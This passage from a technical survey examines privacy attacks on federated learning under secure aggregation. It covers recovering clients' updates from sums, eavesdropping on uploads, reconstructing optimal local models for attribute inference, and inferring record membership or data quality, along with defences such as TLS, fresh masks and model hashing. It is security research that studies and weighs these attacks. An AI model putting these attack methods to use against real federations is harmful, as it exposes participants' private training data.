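In tests with artificial updates, the method worked with up to 1,024 clients, with 10% taking part in each round. A caption in the paper's appendix gives 200 rounds for the tests with 512 to 1,024 clients. This must be an error, since the same appendix says that recovery fails with fewer rounds than clients. The tests show that the search is feasible at this scale, but they don't measure how much real updates vary.

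A more realistic test used updates from actual local training, with federated averaging over 100 clients and 200 rounds, which leaves 100 relations for finding each client's column. The failures arose when each client trained on a different 90% of its data each round. This matters more for clients whose data keeps changing, such as phone keyboards, than for a hospital with an archive of old scans.

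The main experiments held the global model fixed, but the appendix includes an honest-but-curious version in which it changes as usual. With a learning rate (training step size) of 0.001, the attack worked when clients made few passes over their data. It typically failed at 0.01, where the global model changes faster. Since 0.01 is a common rate, normal training would often have stopped the attack.

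To measure what an attacker could gain from separated updates, the researchers applied gradient inversion and compared the resulting images with the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score that is higher for closer copies. Images recovered from one client's update scored 36.5 dB, compared with 6.1 dB for images recovered from a mixture of 32 clients' updates.

A score of 36.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5% of the full brightness range, which is hard to see, and a score of 6.1 to an error of about half the range. A plain mid-grey rectangle is never off by more than half the range at any point, so it always scores at least 6.0. The attacker's reconstruction from the mixture of 32 therefore scored about the same as a grey rectangle would in the worst case.

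Separated updates also improved property inference, in which an attacker determines whether training data has a characteristic the model was not meant to predict. The attacker can then tell which client's data has it, and *Gradient Disaggregation* presents this loss of anonymity as a main consequence of the attack.

### How restrictive the conditions are

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, argue that the attack works only in a narrow setting, where the server sends out the same global model every round and has side information about participation, and clients train on the same local data each time. They also consider it of limited use when clients train on a randomly drawn batch each round, and inapplicable to large deployments, where a client most likely takes part only once. *Per-element Secure Aggregation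 against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* calls a related attack unrealistic because the same client would have to receive an unchanged model for hundreds of rounds.

The point about large deployments is correct. Training on phones usually ends after far fewer rounds than there are devices, so the observer gets no relations.

The attack also worked on a slowly changing global model, so Pasquini and colleagues overstate the requirement when they say the model must be fixed. But the successful runs needed a low learning rate and few local passes, so the global model must be nearly constant, as it was in So and colleagues' test. This can happen because the server freezes the model or because training has slowed down.

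A server that deliberately freezes the model is no longer honest-but-curious, and the model doesn't improve during those rounds. A malicious server also has faster options, including the single-round attack that Pasquini and colleagues devised. The honest-but-curious version is therefore more worrying, despite its lower success rate. It leaves no trace in the training, and anyone who later obtains the stored global models and device logs could attempt it.

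The method tolerates some noise, so a client's updates don't have to be identical, but changing a tenth of the local data was enough to cause failures. Random batches are a bigger obstacle. If a client takes one step per round on 20 of its 1,000 examples, two of its updates will usually share no examples. An observer can average out some of this variation, but only over many more rounds in which the client's underlying update stays the same.

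The need for side information protects only systems that hide which clients took part in each round. A server that already has this list can skip the counts and the integer programs. The method therefore matters most for a fairly narrow group of deployments with at most around a thousand clients, more rounds than clients, stable local data, anonymous participation and separate training logs for each device. A manufacturer training a fault detector on 300 machines could fit this description, but a maker of phone keyboards almost certainly would not.

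### Attacks without device counts

Later attacks avoid some of these conditions in particular settings. *SRATTA* (2023) attacks federations of institutions using only the aggregated models from federated averaging. It recovers individual training examples and groups those from the same client, without first reconstructing anyone's update, so mixing may not hide whose data is whose. The attack requires a fully connected first layer, and image models usually start with a different kind.

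The attack in *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) needs neither device counts nor a frozen model, because it uses a single round. It targets decentralised federated learning, which has no server. Each participant, or node, averages its own model with those of its neighbours in a network, and secure aggregation hides the neighbours' individual models and their weights. Colluding nodes each hold a different average of the same honest nodes' models, and the attack uses these averages in place of the sums from successive rounds. The averages all come from the same moment, so the models don't drift between them.

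The colluding nodes convert the averages into whole numbers and treat finding the unknown weights as a version of the hidden subset sum problem from cryptography. The weights become small whole numbers, or zeros and ones if all neighbours count equally, so a column of them is a short vector. Cryptographers have good algorithms for finding short vectors in a lattice, which is the set of all whole-number combinations of a given set of vectors. The attack uses one of these algorithms to find relations between the averages, and a stronger one to find short columns that satisfy them. It then discards combinations that contradict what the colluding nodes know, such as how many neighbours each of them has or what the weights must add up to.

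Yu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of several settings, with a new random network for each trial. They counted a trial as successful if the list of candidate columns included all the true ones.

| Nodes | Links | Share colluding | Successful trials | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60% | 98% | 1,497.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 70% | 92% | 88.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 17.7 |
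| 20 | 40 | 70% | 72% | 4,052.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 80% | 97% | 328.4 |

These success rates overstate what the attackers learn, because attackers with a list of 1,497 candidates that includes four true columns must still find the right combination. Knowing who their neighbours were, or how many they had, considerably reduced the number of possible combinations, sometimes to one. Some wrong combinations also produced recognisable images. Even with the right combination, the attackers may not know which honest node each model belongs to.

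The main limitation is the number of colluders the attack needs. After setting aside the honest nodes that are easy to isolate, the attackers need at least as many independent averages as there are honest nodes left. In every trial above, most of the nodes colluded. The attackers can recover exact updates only in the first round, when everyone starts from the same known model. In later rounds they can recover the honest nodes' local models, but not the starting models they would need to subtract to get the updates. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of honest nodes, so the method is unlikely to scale to the 1,024 clients of the earlier synthetic tests.

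Lattice methods would threaten ordinary federated learning more if a central server could apply them to sums from different rounds without device counts. Drift in clients' updates between rounds would probably prevent this. When Yu and colleagues tested a version designed to tolerate rounding errors, it recovered all the true columns with eight decimal places, given enough parameters. With six decimal places it failed on a standard set of photographs, and with four it found only half of the columns on every dataset. Clients' updates can easily change by more than a millionth between rounds unless the server freezes the model and local training gives the same result every time. No later publication appears to show how a central server without a record of who took part could replace the device counts while letting the global model change at a normal pace.

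## Recovering one client's model from intercepted messages

An observer that can read an individual client's messages sees that client's contribution directly and doesn't have to separate it from a sum. The observer may be an eavesdropper on the client's connection, or the server if the system doesn't use secure aggregation. How much it learns depends on whether clients upload whole local models or only updates, and on whether it also sees the global models the client receives. If it sees messages in both directions, it can estimate the client's optimal local model, which the client never sends.

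### Whole models and updates

*On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (Maity and Chakrabarti, 2025) analyses an eavesdropper that monitors one client's uploads but can't read what the server sends back. The paper defines the client's protection as the expected squared distance between its current local model and the eavesdropper's estimate. In each round, the server selects the client with probability p, and the eavesdropper knows when this happens. The eavesdropper intercepts each upload with probability γ. If it misses an upload, it guesses that update from the previous one.

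If clients upload whole local models, as in standard federated averaging, a single interception gives the eavesdropper an exact copy, regardless of any earlier error. If training continues indefinitely, the eavesdropper will eventually intercept an upload after the client's model has settled, however small γ is, so Maity and Chakrabarti assign these algorithms zero protection. Real training runs end, so γ still affects the risk. If γ is 0.1 and the client uploads 20 times, the eavesdropper has an 88% chance of intercepting at least one local model, which may come from an early round.

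When a client uploads updates instead of full models, an eavesdropper can't always recover its current model by adding the latest update to its previous local model. Suppose a client receives a global model of 10 and trains it to 12. When the server next selects the client, the global model is 15, and the client trains it to 14, so its update is −1. An eavesdropper who knows the earlier local model and adds the new update gets 12 − 1 = 11 instead of 14. The error of 3 is the difference between the client's last local model, 12, and the global model it received next, 15.

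The eavesdropper can try to guess this gap. Let rₜ be the error in its guess in round t, and e₀ its error at the start. If it intercepts every upload, its total error is e₀ plus the values of rₜ for the rounds that the client joined. Averaging over the random selection gives a protection of

‖e₀ + p Σ rₜ‖² + p(1 − p) Σ ‖rₜ‖²

The first term is the square of the average error, and the second is the variance that random selection adds. The updates don't appear in the formula because the eavesdropper knows them exactly. Maity and Chakrabarti suggest that a server could choose p to maximise this expression. But the formula treats the gaps as fixed, when the global model actually moves further between a client's rounds if the server selects that client less often. Changing p also changes rₜ, so the formula alone isn't enough to find the best value of p.

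### The CIFAR-10 tests

Maity and Chakrabarti divided CIFAR-10 equally among eight clients, who trained LeNet-5 for 30 rounds and uploaded updates. An eavesdropper monitored one client and intercepted half of its uploads. Across four training settings, the client's model reached 55% to 63% accuracy on test images. The eavesdropper's estimate of that model reached 20% to 30% when it started from the client's first local model, but only about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, when it started from zero. In the setting where all eight clients joined every round, intercepting every upload raised the estimate's final accuracy only from about 12% to 13%.

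The eavesdropper in these tests was unusually weak because it always guessed that the gap was zero. Suppose training has settled, and in every round the client receives a global model of 10 and trains it to 12, so its update is always 2. This eavesdropper would add up the updates and estimate 12, then 14, then 16, although the client's trained model is still 12. A better eavesdropper would subtract the previous update before adding the new one and get 12 every time. The tests show that adding up a client's updates fails, but a more careful method might do much better.

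In a second experiment, clients uploaded either plain updates or whole local models with noise added for differential privacy. The eavesdropper intercepted two of the noisy models in a row. In both cases, it reconstructed training images by gradient inversion, then measured how accurately its copy of the model classified them. The accuracy was 13% to 38% with differential privacy and below 1% with plain updates.

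Maity and Chakrabarti conclude that uploading updates protects training much better, but this measure is hard to interpret. Guessing would score about 10%, so a score below 1% doesn't simply show how little of the model the eavesdropper has. The reconstructed images were also clearer when clients uploaded plain updates, so their data was less well protected. The noise was weak too. The experiment set the privacy parameter ε to 100 (lower values mean stronger privacy) because stricter settings made the client's model much less accurate. An operator can also combine the two defences by adding noise to updates, but the experiment didn't test this.

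### Reading the global model as well

The advantage of uploading updates disappears if the eavesdropper also reads the global model that the client received:

Lₜ = Gₜ + uₜ

The eavesdropper could also read Gₜ from another participant's connection or join the federation as a client itself.

An eavesdropper that reads every client's uploads may not need the broadcasts. Kherani and Mitra consider this case in *ModShift* (2025). Their follow-up, *MaxModShift* (2026), calls the case of a single tapped connection "very constrained". If the eavesdropper knows the averaging weights, it can compute each round's average update and add it to its estimate of the global model. The estimate then changes exactly as the global model does, so its only error is the error in the starting estimate.

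If training starts at 10 and the first average update is 2.5, an eavesdropper who starts from 0 will estimate the global model as 2.5 instead of 12.5, and the estimate will stay exactly 10 too low in every later round. Intercepting the global model in any round removes this error, as does knowing the starting model, which may be public. Missing a round's uploads adds a permanent error equal to that round's average update. An eavesdropper who has the correct global model can add each client's update to it to obtain that client's local model.

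### Estimating the optimal local model

A client's optimal local model fits only that client's data, so it reveals more about the data than the local model the client returns in a round. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* (Driouich, Neglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that estimates the optimal model from a set of exchanged pairs, each containing a global model and the local model the client returned. The paper calls the optimal model the "local model".

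The attack works because a client's update shows how training on its data changes the global model. If the client received its optimal local model, training would leave that model unchanged. The attacker therefore learns how the updates depend on the global model and looks for the model at which the update would be zero.

For linear regression, this calculation can be exact. Suppose the client has n examples, with inputs X and outcomes y, and minimises the mean squared error ‖XL − y‖² / n. Write L* for its optimal local model. The gradient at L is (2/n)XᵀX(L − L*), so one training step on all the data, with learning rate η, multiplies the distance from L* by I − A, where

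A = (2η/n)XᵀX

and I is the identity matrix. After E such steps,

Lₜ − L* = (I − A)ᴱ (Gₜ − L*)

Subtracting Gₜ − L* from both sides gives the update:

uₜ = WL* − WGₜ, where W = I − (I − A)ᴱ

The update is thus a linear function of the global model plus a constant. With d parameters, W has d² unknown entries and the constant WL* has another d. Each exchange provides d equations, so d + 1 exchanges are enough to find both. The attacker then multiplies WL* by the inverse of W to get L*. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning rate or the number of local steps.

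With one parameter, two exchanges suffice.

| Exchange | Global model received | Local model returned | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | −2 |

Lowering the global model by 2 shrank the update by 1, so W is 0.5. When the global model is 8, the update is −2, and it would reach zero if the global model fell by another 4. The optimal local model is therefore 4, although the client never returned a model below 6.

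The exact result requires W to be invertible, which at normal learning rates means the client's data must determine all d parameters. The d + 1 global models must also differ enough to give independent equations. Driouich and colleagues constructed a case in which any attack needs about d exchanges, so no method can do much better in general.

Clients usually train on small batches, which adds noise to their updates. The attacker can then fit the linear function by least squares. Driouich and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error that halves when the attacker collects four times as many exchanges. The bound assumes many clients and global models that vary in every direction. Once training has settled, successive exchanges give almost the same equation, and noise can hide the small differences between them. Recovery from sums, by contrast, requires a global model that hardly changes.

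*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) fits the same relationship in reverse, predicting the global model from the update. The optimal local model is then the prediction for an update of zero, which takes a single matrix calculation. This is also exact when the updates have no noise. When they are noisy, the reversed fit biases the estimate towards the average global model, and collecting more exchanges doesn't remove the bias. The paper's error bound shrinks towards zero as exchanges accumulate, so it doesn't account for this bias.

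### A heuristic for neural networks

When a client trains a neural network, its updates don't depend linearly on the global model, so Driouich and colleagues replaced the linear function with a second neural network. They trained it on the intercepted exchanges to predict the client's update from the global model. They then searched for the global model with the smallest predicted update and used it as their estimate of the client's model.

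They tested this on four datasets, each split among ten clients:

- Flight Prices, with ticket prices from ten airlines
- Adult, with personal records for predicting income
- Leaf Synthetic, an artificial benchmark
- AT&T, with photographs of 40 people's faces

The clients trained fully connected networks for 1,000 rounds, and the attacker read one round in ten. The networks for all data except the face photographs had three hidden layers of 256 neurons, with 131,072 parameters in the connections between these layers alone. The linear theory would require more than 131,000 exchanges for a model of that size, but the attacker had 100. These could show how the client's updates respond to changes in at most 99 independent directions, so the attack depends on the second network generalising well.

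The table compares how well the models fit the clients' own training data, which is where an optimal local model should excel.

| Dataset | Measure | Global model | Reconstructed model | Optimal local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Prices | Average error | 16.4% | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| Adult | Accuracy | 74.4% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Leaf Synthetic | Accuracy | 77.0% | 83.8% | 89.9% |
| AT&T | Accuracy | 74.3% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

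The reconstruction closed about a third of the gap on Adult, half on Flight Prices and Leaf Synthetic, and nearly all of it on AT&T. But a good fit doesn't mean the attacker has recovered the parameters. Driouich and colleagues also measured the models' similarity by comparing explanations of their predictions. On AT&T, the reconstructed model scored only 57% for similarity to the optimal local model, barely more than the 55% for the last local model the client returned. On the other datasets it scored 78% to 88%, 11 to 18 points higher than the global model.

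### What an attacker gains

Attackers use these models mainly for attribute inference. The attacker has most of a client's records, including the outcome the model predicts, and wants to fill in a missing sensitive field such as gender. It tries each possible value and keeps the one that brings the model's prediction closest to the known outcome.

For linear regression with a yes-or-no attribute, Diana and colleagues proved that the attacker's accuracy is at least

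1 − 4E / a²

where E is the model's mean squared error on the client's data and a is the coefficient of the sensitive attribute. A wrong guess requires an error of at least a/2 on that record. If a is 10 and E is 5, each wrongly guessed record has a squared error of at least 25, so at most one record in five can be wrong. The optimal local model has the smallest possible E, which is why attackers want it.

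The usual alternative is a gradient-based attack, which looks for the attribute values that best explain the client's updates. Driouich and colleagues found that attacking their reconstructed neural networks was about 5 percentage points more accurate on each of three datasets, for example 73.1% against 67.6% on Adult. The gradient-based attack also became less accurate as clients' datasets grew, while the accuracy of the attack on reconstructed models stayed stable.

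Diana and colleagues report a much larger advantage of up to 30 percentage points, but for an ideal attacker who is given the optimal local model. Four clients trained a neural network to predict income, and the attacker inferred gender. In their main experiments with neural networks, the eavesdropper used the last local model that the client had uploaded instead of reconstructing the optimal one. The table shows how often each attacker correctly inferred the attribute, which was gender in the income data and smoking in the medical data.

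| Attacker | Income, Louisiana | Income, 51 regions | Medical charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper, gradient-based attack | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| Eavesdropper, last uploaded model | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Server that alters messages for 50 rounds | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| Ideal attacker with the optimal local model | 94.3% | 78.3% | 96.8% |

An eavesdropper therefore gained 15 points in Louisiana and 9 on medical charges, but less than 1 across the 51 regions. The server nearly matched the ideal attacker because the client in effect trained alone. The server kept sending the client a modified version of the client's own model, which an honest-but-curious server can't do.

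The Louisiana figures also depend on how the researchers divided the data. They gave half of the clients mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the other half the reverse. In the setting shown in the table, about 90% of each client's records followed that client's pattern, so someone who knew the pattern could infer gender from income alone with about 90% accuracy. When the researchers spread the records evenly, the eavesdropper did slightly worse with the last uploaded model than with the gradient-based attack.

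The evidence for reconstruction is strongest for linear models. On simplified versions of the income data and on the medical data, the eavesdropper's reconstructed linear model came within 0.1 points of the ideal attacker's accuracy on all three tasks and beat the gradient-based attack by 6 to 7 points. The evidence conflicts for neural networks that classify records. Driouich and colleagues found gains on Adult and Leaf Synthetic, but Diana and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which gradient-based attacks did better than attacks on models.

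### What transport encryption stops

Transport encryption, usually TLS, the protocol that also secures websites, encrypts messages between each client and the server in both directions. A passive eavesdropper then can't read the global models or the uploads, so all the attacks in this section fail for an outsider. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), eavesdroppers in practice often exploit unsecured Wi-Fi or inadequate encryption, and they need little more than packet-capture tools. For an operator worried about outsiders, encrypting connections properly matters far more than whether the system sends whole models or updates.

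Kherani and Mitra propose a different defence, in which each client distorts its update and secretly tells the server how to undo the distortion. In their tests, the client added the same number to every entry of the update. An eavesdropper got a much worse model, but could still find the difference between any two entries of the update by subtracting one from the other. The scheme also needs a secret channel to send that number. The client and server could instead use that channel to agree on an encryption key and hide the whole update.

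TLS doesn't hide which devices contact the server or when. It also can't protect messages on a compromised client device or on network equipment that decrypts traffic before it reaches the server.

The server decrypts everything it receives, and *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that servers typically combine the parameters unencrypted. Without secure aggregation, the server therefore has every exchange that the attack of Driouich and colleagues requires, and more than most eavesdroppers could collect.

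With secure aggregation, if the server could recover individual clients' updates from the sums, it could in principle combine them with the global models it already knows to estimate optimal local models. But the server can separate the sums only if the updates stay nearly constant, and to estimate an optimal local model it needs updates that change as the global model changes.

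## What secure aggregation still reveals over many rounds

A server can recover whole updates from the sums only if the updates hardly change between rounds, and during much of training they change too quickly. But under less strict conditions, the server can sometimes use the same sums to learn a single fact about each client, such as whether its data includes a particular record. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this even when it works perfectly, because it protects only the clients' messages, and the server can still analyse the sums.

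### What the guarantee covers

Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns nothing beyond the sum. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, write this as

I(Y; X | s, z) = 0

X is all the clients' updates in a round, Y is the masked messages they send, s is the sum of the updates, and z is everything known to clients who collude with the server. I is mutual information, the number of bits Y reveals about X. The vertical bar means "given", so the condition is that an observer who already has s and z learns nothing more about X from the messages. Protocols that expand short seeds into long masks, such as the one by Bonawitz and colleagues, meet a slightly weaker condition that holds only against observers with realistic computing power.

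The equation is conditional on the sum, so it doesn't limit what the sum itself reveals. It still holds if a server colludes with four of five hospitals and subtracts their updates from the sum to get the fifth hospital's update.

*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods et al., 2023) extends the guarantee to a whole training run. It proves that an attacker learns no more from the real protocol than from an imaginary trusted party that collects the updates and releases only certain permitted information. In every round, this party gives an attacker who controls the server the list of chosen clients, the list of those who dropped out, and the sum of the honest clients' updates. The lists make up the participation matrix P, and the sums make up the table S. A server that solves S = PU + Z for the clients' updates doesn't break the protocol, because it uses only information that the security definition permits.

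The definition also lets the attacker choose which clients to leave out of a sum, provided enough remain, because a server can pretend a message arrived too late. In a federation of 30 hospitals that all send updates every round, a dishonest server could leave out a different hospital in each of 30 rounds. The resulting participation matrix has full rank, and the hospitals would see only an occasional late message. Drift would still limit how accurately the server could recover their updates.

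### Why fresh masks don't protect the sums

Clients need new masks in every round. Suppose a client's masks add up to 11 and its update is 5, so it sends 16. If it reuses the masks in the next round, when its update is 8, it sends 19, and the server can subtract the first message from the second to learn that the update rose by 3.

Reusing shared masks across rounds is even more dangerous when clients drop out. If a client drops out of one round, the remaining clients help the server rebuild the masks they share with that client. If the client completes the next round, the other clients help the server remove its private mask. If the shared masks were the same in both rounds, the server could remove every mask from the client's message in the second round and read its update.

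*Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) argues that the MicroSecAgg protocol has this flaw because each client keeps one mask throughout training. The attack is doubtful, however, because each client sends a number raised to the power of its masked update, and that number changes every round. To compare two rounds, the attacker must first recover the masked updates from what the client sent, which means computing discrete logarithms. MicroSecAgg relies on this being infeasible when the mask is large and random, and the paper reports no experiment in which it was done.

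Ma and colleagues avoid reusing seeds without requiring a new key exchange every round. Each pair of clients keeps a long-term secret and combines it with the round number to derive a new seed. A malicious server could still request a client's shared masks in one round, then request that round's private mask in a later round. To prevent this, clients attach the round number to the encrypted seeds, and the helpers who decrypt them agree on the current round before responding.

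These precautions make messages from different rounds look unrelated, but the masks still cancel within each round, so the server gets the same sums whichever masks the clients use. Fresh masks therefore don't protect against an attack that uses only the sums.

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) includes a proof that shows exactly where the protection ends. The protocol uses two servers that must not collude. Suppose a user's model has one parameter, equal to 12, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The user derives a pseudorandom number, say 70, from a secret key and the round number, and sends 12 − 70 = 42 to the first server. The second server has the same key, so it can calculate the 70 itself. Each server adds up its numbers for all users. The second server then masks its total with a key that only it and the users hold and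 sends the result to the first server, which adds its own total. The users download this sum and remove the mask to get the new global model, which neither server has seen.

Zhou proves that security over many rounds reduces to security in a single round. Each number a server receives looks random, and numbers from different rounds are independent because the round number is used to compute each one. A server therefore gains nothing by comparing the messages it receives across rounds, even if the users' models hardly change.

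The theorem assumes that no user colludes with a server. Every user can read the global model in every round, and both servers know whose models went into it. If a single user passes the global models to one server, that server has all the sums as well as the complete participation matrix. Zhou treats such collusion separately and claims only that it reveals nothing "beyond what the adversary is already authorized to observe". The adversary is authorized to observe the global models, so the proof doesn't rule out the attack by So and colleagues.

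### Finding out who holds a particular record

*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* introduced PROLIN, an attack that looks for one property of each client. In the main example, the server tries to determine which clients trained on a particular record it has, such as one person's photograph. The server follows the protocol and uses only the sums, the global models, the participation matrix and some data of its own that resembles the clients' data.

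For each round, the server trains that round's global model on many small batches of its own data, half of which include the target record. It then fits a logistic regression to distinguish updates computed with the record from those computed without it. The regression scores each update by taking a weighted sum of its entries. Because the score is linear, the score of a sum of updates equals the sum of their scores. The server can therefore score the sums it receives and solve for one score per client instead of millions of update entries.

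Suppose an update scores about 1 if the client has the record and about 0 if it doesn't.

| Participants | Score of the sum |
|---|---|
| A, B | 1.1 |
| B, C | 0.2 |
| A, C | 1.1 |

Solving for the individual scores, as for updates, gives 1.0 for A and 0.1 for each of the others, so A almost certainly has the record.

If the server used ordinary least squares and the same weights in every round, it would get the same scores by reconstructing the updates first, since both steps are linear. PROLIN does better because it fits new weights each round and relies more on rounds where the regression separates the two kinds of update well. It also shrinks the estimated scores towards zero, which adds a little bias but makes them less sensitive to noise. It then searches for the assignment of records to clients that best explains the scores, given how widely the scores vary in each round.

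The researchers tested PROLIN with 50 clients, five of which had the property. Ten clients took part in each of 300 rounds. They trained versions of LeNet on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing or CIFAR-10 photographs, making one pass over their data per round. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged clients that have the property) and recall (the share of clients with the property that the attack flags). An attacker who finds four of the five clients and wrongly flags one other scores 80%, while one who flags every client scores 18%.

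In one test for a particular record, PROLIN reached 86% accuracy. Its lowest accuracy across all properties was 69%, compared with 56% for an attack that reconstructs the updates first. The reconstruction attack reached 83% in one test after 20 rounds, but its accuracy then fell quickly, and a real attacker wouldn't know when to stop. PROLIN's accuracy was steadier, but it needed about twice as many rounds as clients, or 100 rounds in these tests.

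A record is easiest to detect early in training, when gradients are large, and the difference between updates with and without it shrinks as the model improves. A model that is still changing too quickly for So and colleagues' attack may therefore be more vulnerable to this one.

The tests favoured the attacker in other ways. The clients' datasets were small, with 25 or 50 photographs each in some CIFAR-10 tests. The attack became less accurate as datasets grew, because each record then has less influence on the update. The researchers also split the data among clients at random, so the server's own sample closely resembled every client's. A hospital with 50,000 scans from unusual equipment would be much harder to attack.

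An operator can use the same method to find clients who sabotage training. In the experiments, some clients reversed the sign of their updates and others trained to increase the model's error. PROLIN usually detected both kinds of sabotage more easily than it detected a single record, because sabotage changes the whole update. In one CIFAR-10 test, however, the attack that first reconstructs updates identified every client who trained to increase the error, with no false alarms, while PROLIN scored 76%. The reconstruction attack became less accurate as the number of clients grew, with its score falling from 100% with 50 clients to 69% with 100 and 21% with 200.

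### Ranking clients by the quality of their data

A server can rank clients by the quality of their data without analysing their updates. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020), Pejó and Biczók do this using only how much the global model improves in each round and who took part. If the model improves more in one round than in the round before, they raise the scores of the later round's participants and lower those of the earlier round's. Over many rounds, clients with mislabelled or noisy data tend to rank lowest. They tested this on image recognition.

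Suppose test accuracy rises by 3 points when clients A and B take part, but by only 1 point when C takes part with either of them. If contributions were additive, A and B would each contribute 1.5 points and C would contribute −0.5. Real contributions aren't exactly additive, and accuracy rises more slowly later in training whoever takes part, so a ranking of the clients is more reliable than the individual values.

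This kind of inference needs only the successive global models, a test set and a list of which clients took part in each round. Anyone with these can try it, including a client that takes part in every round. A ranking of whose data is poor could harm companies that compete with each other, even though it exposes no one's records.

### How leakage falls as more clients join

Elkordy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much the sums reveal about one client's data. They consider K clients who each take a single gradient step per round on a random batch of B examples. The information that a round's sum reveals about one client's update is at most

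Cr / ((K − 1)B) + (r / 2) · log₂(K / (K − 1))

bits. Here r is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which is at most the number of parameters and often far fewer. C is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. The other clients' updates act as noise that hides the client's own, so both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/K. Over T rounds, the limit is T times as high.

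With r = 1,000 and 20 clients, the second term is 37 bits per round. After 40 rounds it totals 1,480 bits, slightly more than the 1,403 bits that Elkordy and colleagues estimate a CIFAR-10 image contains. Even without the first term, the limit is therefore too high to rule out that an image is exposed.

Summing over more clients helps less if the server selects the K clients at random each round. Each client then takes part in about TK/N of the T rounds, where N is the total number of clients. Doubling K cuts the limit per round by slightly more than half but doubles the number of rounds a client joins, so the limit over the whole training run barely falls. Raising K from 10 to 100 lowers it by less than 10%. Recruiting more clients or training for fewer rounds lowers it much more.

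Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the actual leakage with a neural network trained to measure mutual information. When more than 20 clients each took one gradient step on 32 images, a round's sum revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch of CIFAR-10 photographs and less than 2% for handwritten digits. With federated averaging, it revealed less than 0.1% of the information in the client's whole dataset. But each client had 1,000 photographs, so even 0.1% is as much information as one photograph contains. That information may be spread across many photographs, so the sum doesn't necessarily expose any one of them.

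Leakage grew steadily with the number of rounds, as the theory predicts, so methods that need fewer rounds can leak less overall. A simple digit classifier trained by federated averaging reached 85% accuracy after revealing 0.058% of a client's data, or about 400 bits. Training with single gradient steps leaked less per round but took more rounds, and revealed 0.11% before reaching the same accuracy. With 20 clients taking single steps on photographs, raising the batch size from 16 to 256 also reduced leakage, from about 12% of a batch to less than 1%.

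These results provide little evidence about reconstruction from changing groups of clients. In all but one test, the same clients took part in every round, so a server could have recovered only their total. The exception, a test on handwriting from 3,500 people, drew new participants each round but measured leakage only from single rounds.

The proof also relies on assumptions that rule out the most dangerous cases. It assumes each client's update is a new random draw from a distribution that all clients share. When updates stay constant, a server can solve for them exactly, and no finite limit applies. The updates in So and colleagues' experiment were nearly constant. The proof requires a smooth loss function, which excludes most modern image networks, and makes technical assumptions about how the gradients vary.

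### Why this isn't differential privacy

Differential privacy requires that changing one client's data hardly changes the probability of any result, whatever data the other clients have. Elkordy and colleagues show that summing updates can't guarantee this. Suppose three clients' updates are zero in a certain entry and a fourth client's is either 0 or 0.4. The sum reveals the fourth client's value with certainty, so no finite value of the privacy parameter ε can hold.

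Mutual information is an average over the datasets a client might have, so it can stay low even if some of those datasets are completely exposed. If the sum fully reveals a record from one client in a thousand, the average barely changes, but that client has no protection.

Elkordy and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, which is true when all clients have similar data and train every parameter. But in a keyboard model with separate parameters for each word, they can occur whenever someone uses a rare name. The other clients' updates are zero in that name's entries, so adding more clients who never type the name does not hide it.

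### When the server sends out different models

A malicious server can create this situation deliberately. It sends one client the ordinary global model and sends the others versions altered so that their updates to the parameters it wants to read are zero or cancel out. The clients train and mask their updates as usual, the masks cancel, and the sum contains only the first client's update for those parameters. Pasquini and colleagues devised this attack, which needs only one round and doesn't depend on drift.

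The remedy uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the model changes at all. As Ma and colleagues describe it, each client generates its mask from the seed it shares with another client and the hash of the global model it received. If both clients received the same model, they produce the same mask, which cancels as usual. If the server sent them different models, one might add 70 while the other subtracts 22. The remaining 48 hides the sum, and the server can't remove it without knowing both masks. The remedy requires no extra messages between clients and adds almost no overhead.

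The hash shows only whether clients received the same model. It doesn't help if the server sends everyone the same altered model, such as one that amplifies the traces of a particular class of image. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* notes this gap, and also that some systems send clients different models for legitimate reasons, such as personalisation or letting clients train at different times. The hash also can't detect a server that sends everyone an unchanged model for several rounds to keep clients' updates stable, unless clients compare hashes across rounds.

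In Zhou's protocol, which checks more, each user computes a tag, a weighted sum of its model's entries. The users derive the weights from a secret key and change them every round. The servers add up the tags without learning them, and each user checks that the total matches the tag of the global model it receives. A server that sends out an altered or outdated model will almost certainly fail this check unless it colludes with a user. An honest-but-curious server passes every check because it sends out the correct model and analyses the sums afterwards.

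### What newer protocols add

Recent protocols mainly make each sum more efficient to compute. In Flamingo, a small group of clients helps the server remove the masks, so most clients send only one message per round. With Flamingo, Ma and colleagues trained a model on an extended set of handwritten characters in about 40 minutes, compared with roughly three and a half hours with an earlier protocol by Bell and colleagues.

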